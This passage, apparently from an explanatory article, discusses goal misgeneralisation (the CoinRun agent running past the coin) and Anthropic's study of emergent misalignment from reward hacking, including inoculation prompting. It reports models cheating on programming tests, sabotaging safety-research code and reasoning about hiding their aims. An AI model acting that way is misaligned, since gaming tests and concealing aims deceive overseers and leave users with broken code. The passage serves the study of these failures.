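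The reward function ranks going to the goal above pushing against the wall in both corridors, so it is not at fault here. That ranking is also why the time rule seemed so robust earlier. The agent never had an experience that distinguished the two goals. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

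In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Someone who had read the reward would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin.

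An agent that hacks its reward collects a lot of it, so the fault is in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent loses reward, as when it runs past the coin, so a designer who keeps measuring the return in new situations will notice that something is wrong. More varied training also helps, because sometimes placing the coin in the middle of a level encourages the agent to pursue it, but the designer has to think of the right variation. Bewley and Lecue found a similar fault in a reward learned from examples of a car that always started facing right, and could see it in the tree of rules, but a neural network policy has no such rules to read.

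To predict what an agent will do somewhere new, a person therefore has to know both what it was rewarded for and which situations it trained in. In the corridor, the only fact needed about those situations is where the goal was. For a language model trained on a large collection of tasks, nobody can list everything that happened to coincide with reward.

### Telling a model what its reward permits

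The instructions a language model reads during training also influence its behaviour. Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research and reasoning about how to hide its aims.

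The researchers then changed the task instructions to tell the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less in other ways. Anthropic calls this method inoculation prompting. Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct when it cheats against its instructions, and that giving it permission prevents this.

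The tests rewarded the same behaviour under both sets of instructions. Someone who read the scoring code closely enough to find the loophole could have predicted the cheating. Nothing in the code would have helped them predict the sabotage, or that changing the instructions would reduce it.

Developers can use this method only if they suspect that a task can be exploited. Giving the model permission to exploit it also doesn't fix the tests, so a model trained this way may still submit code that passes them without working.
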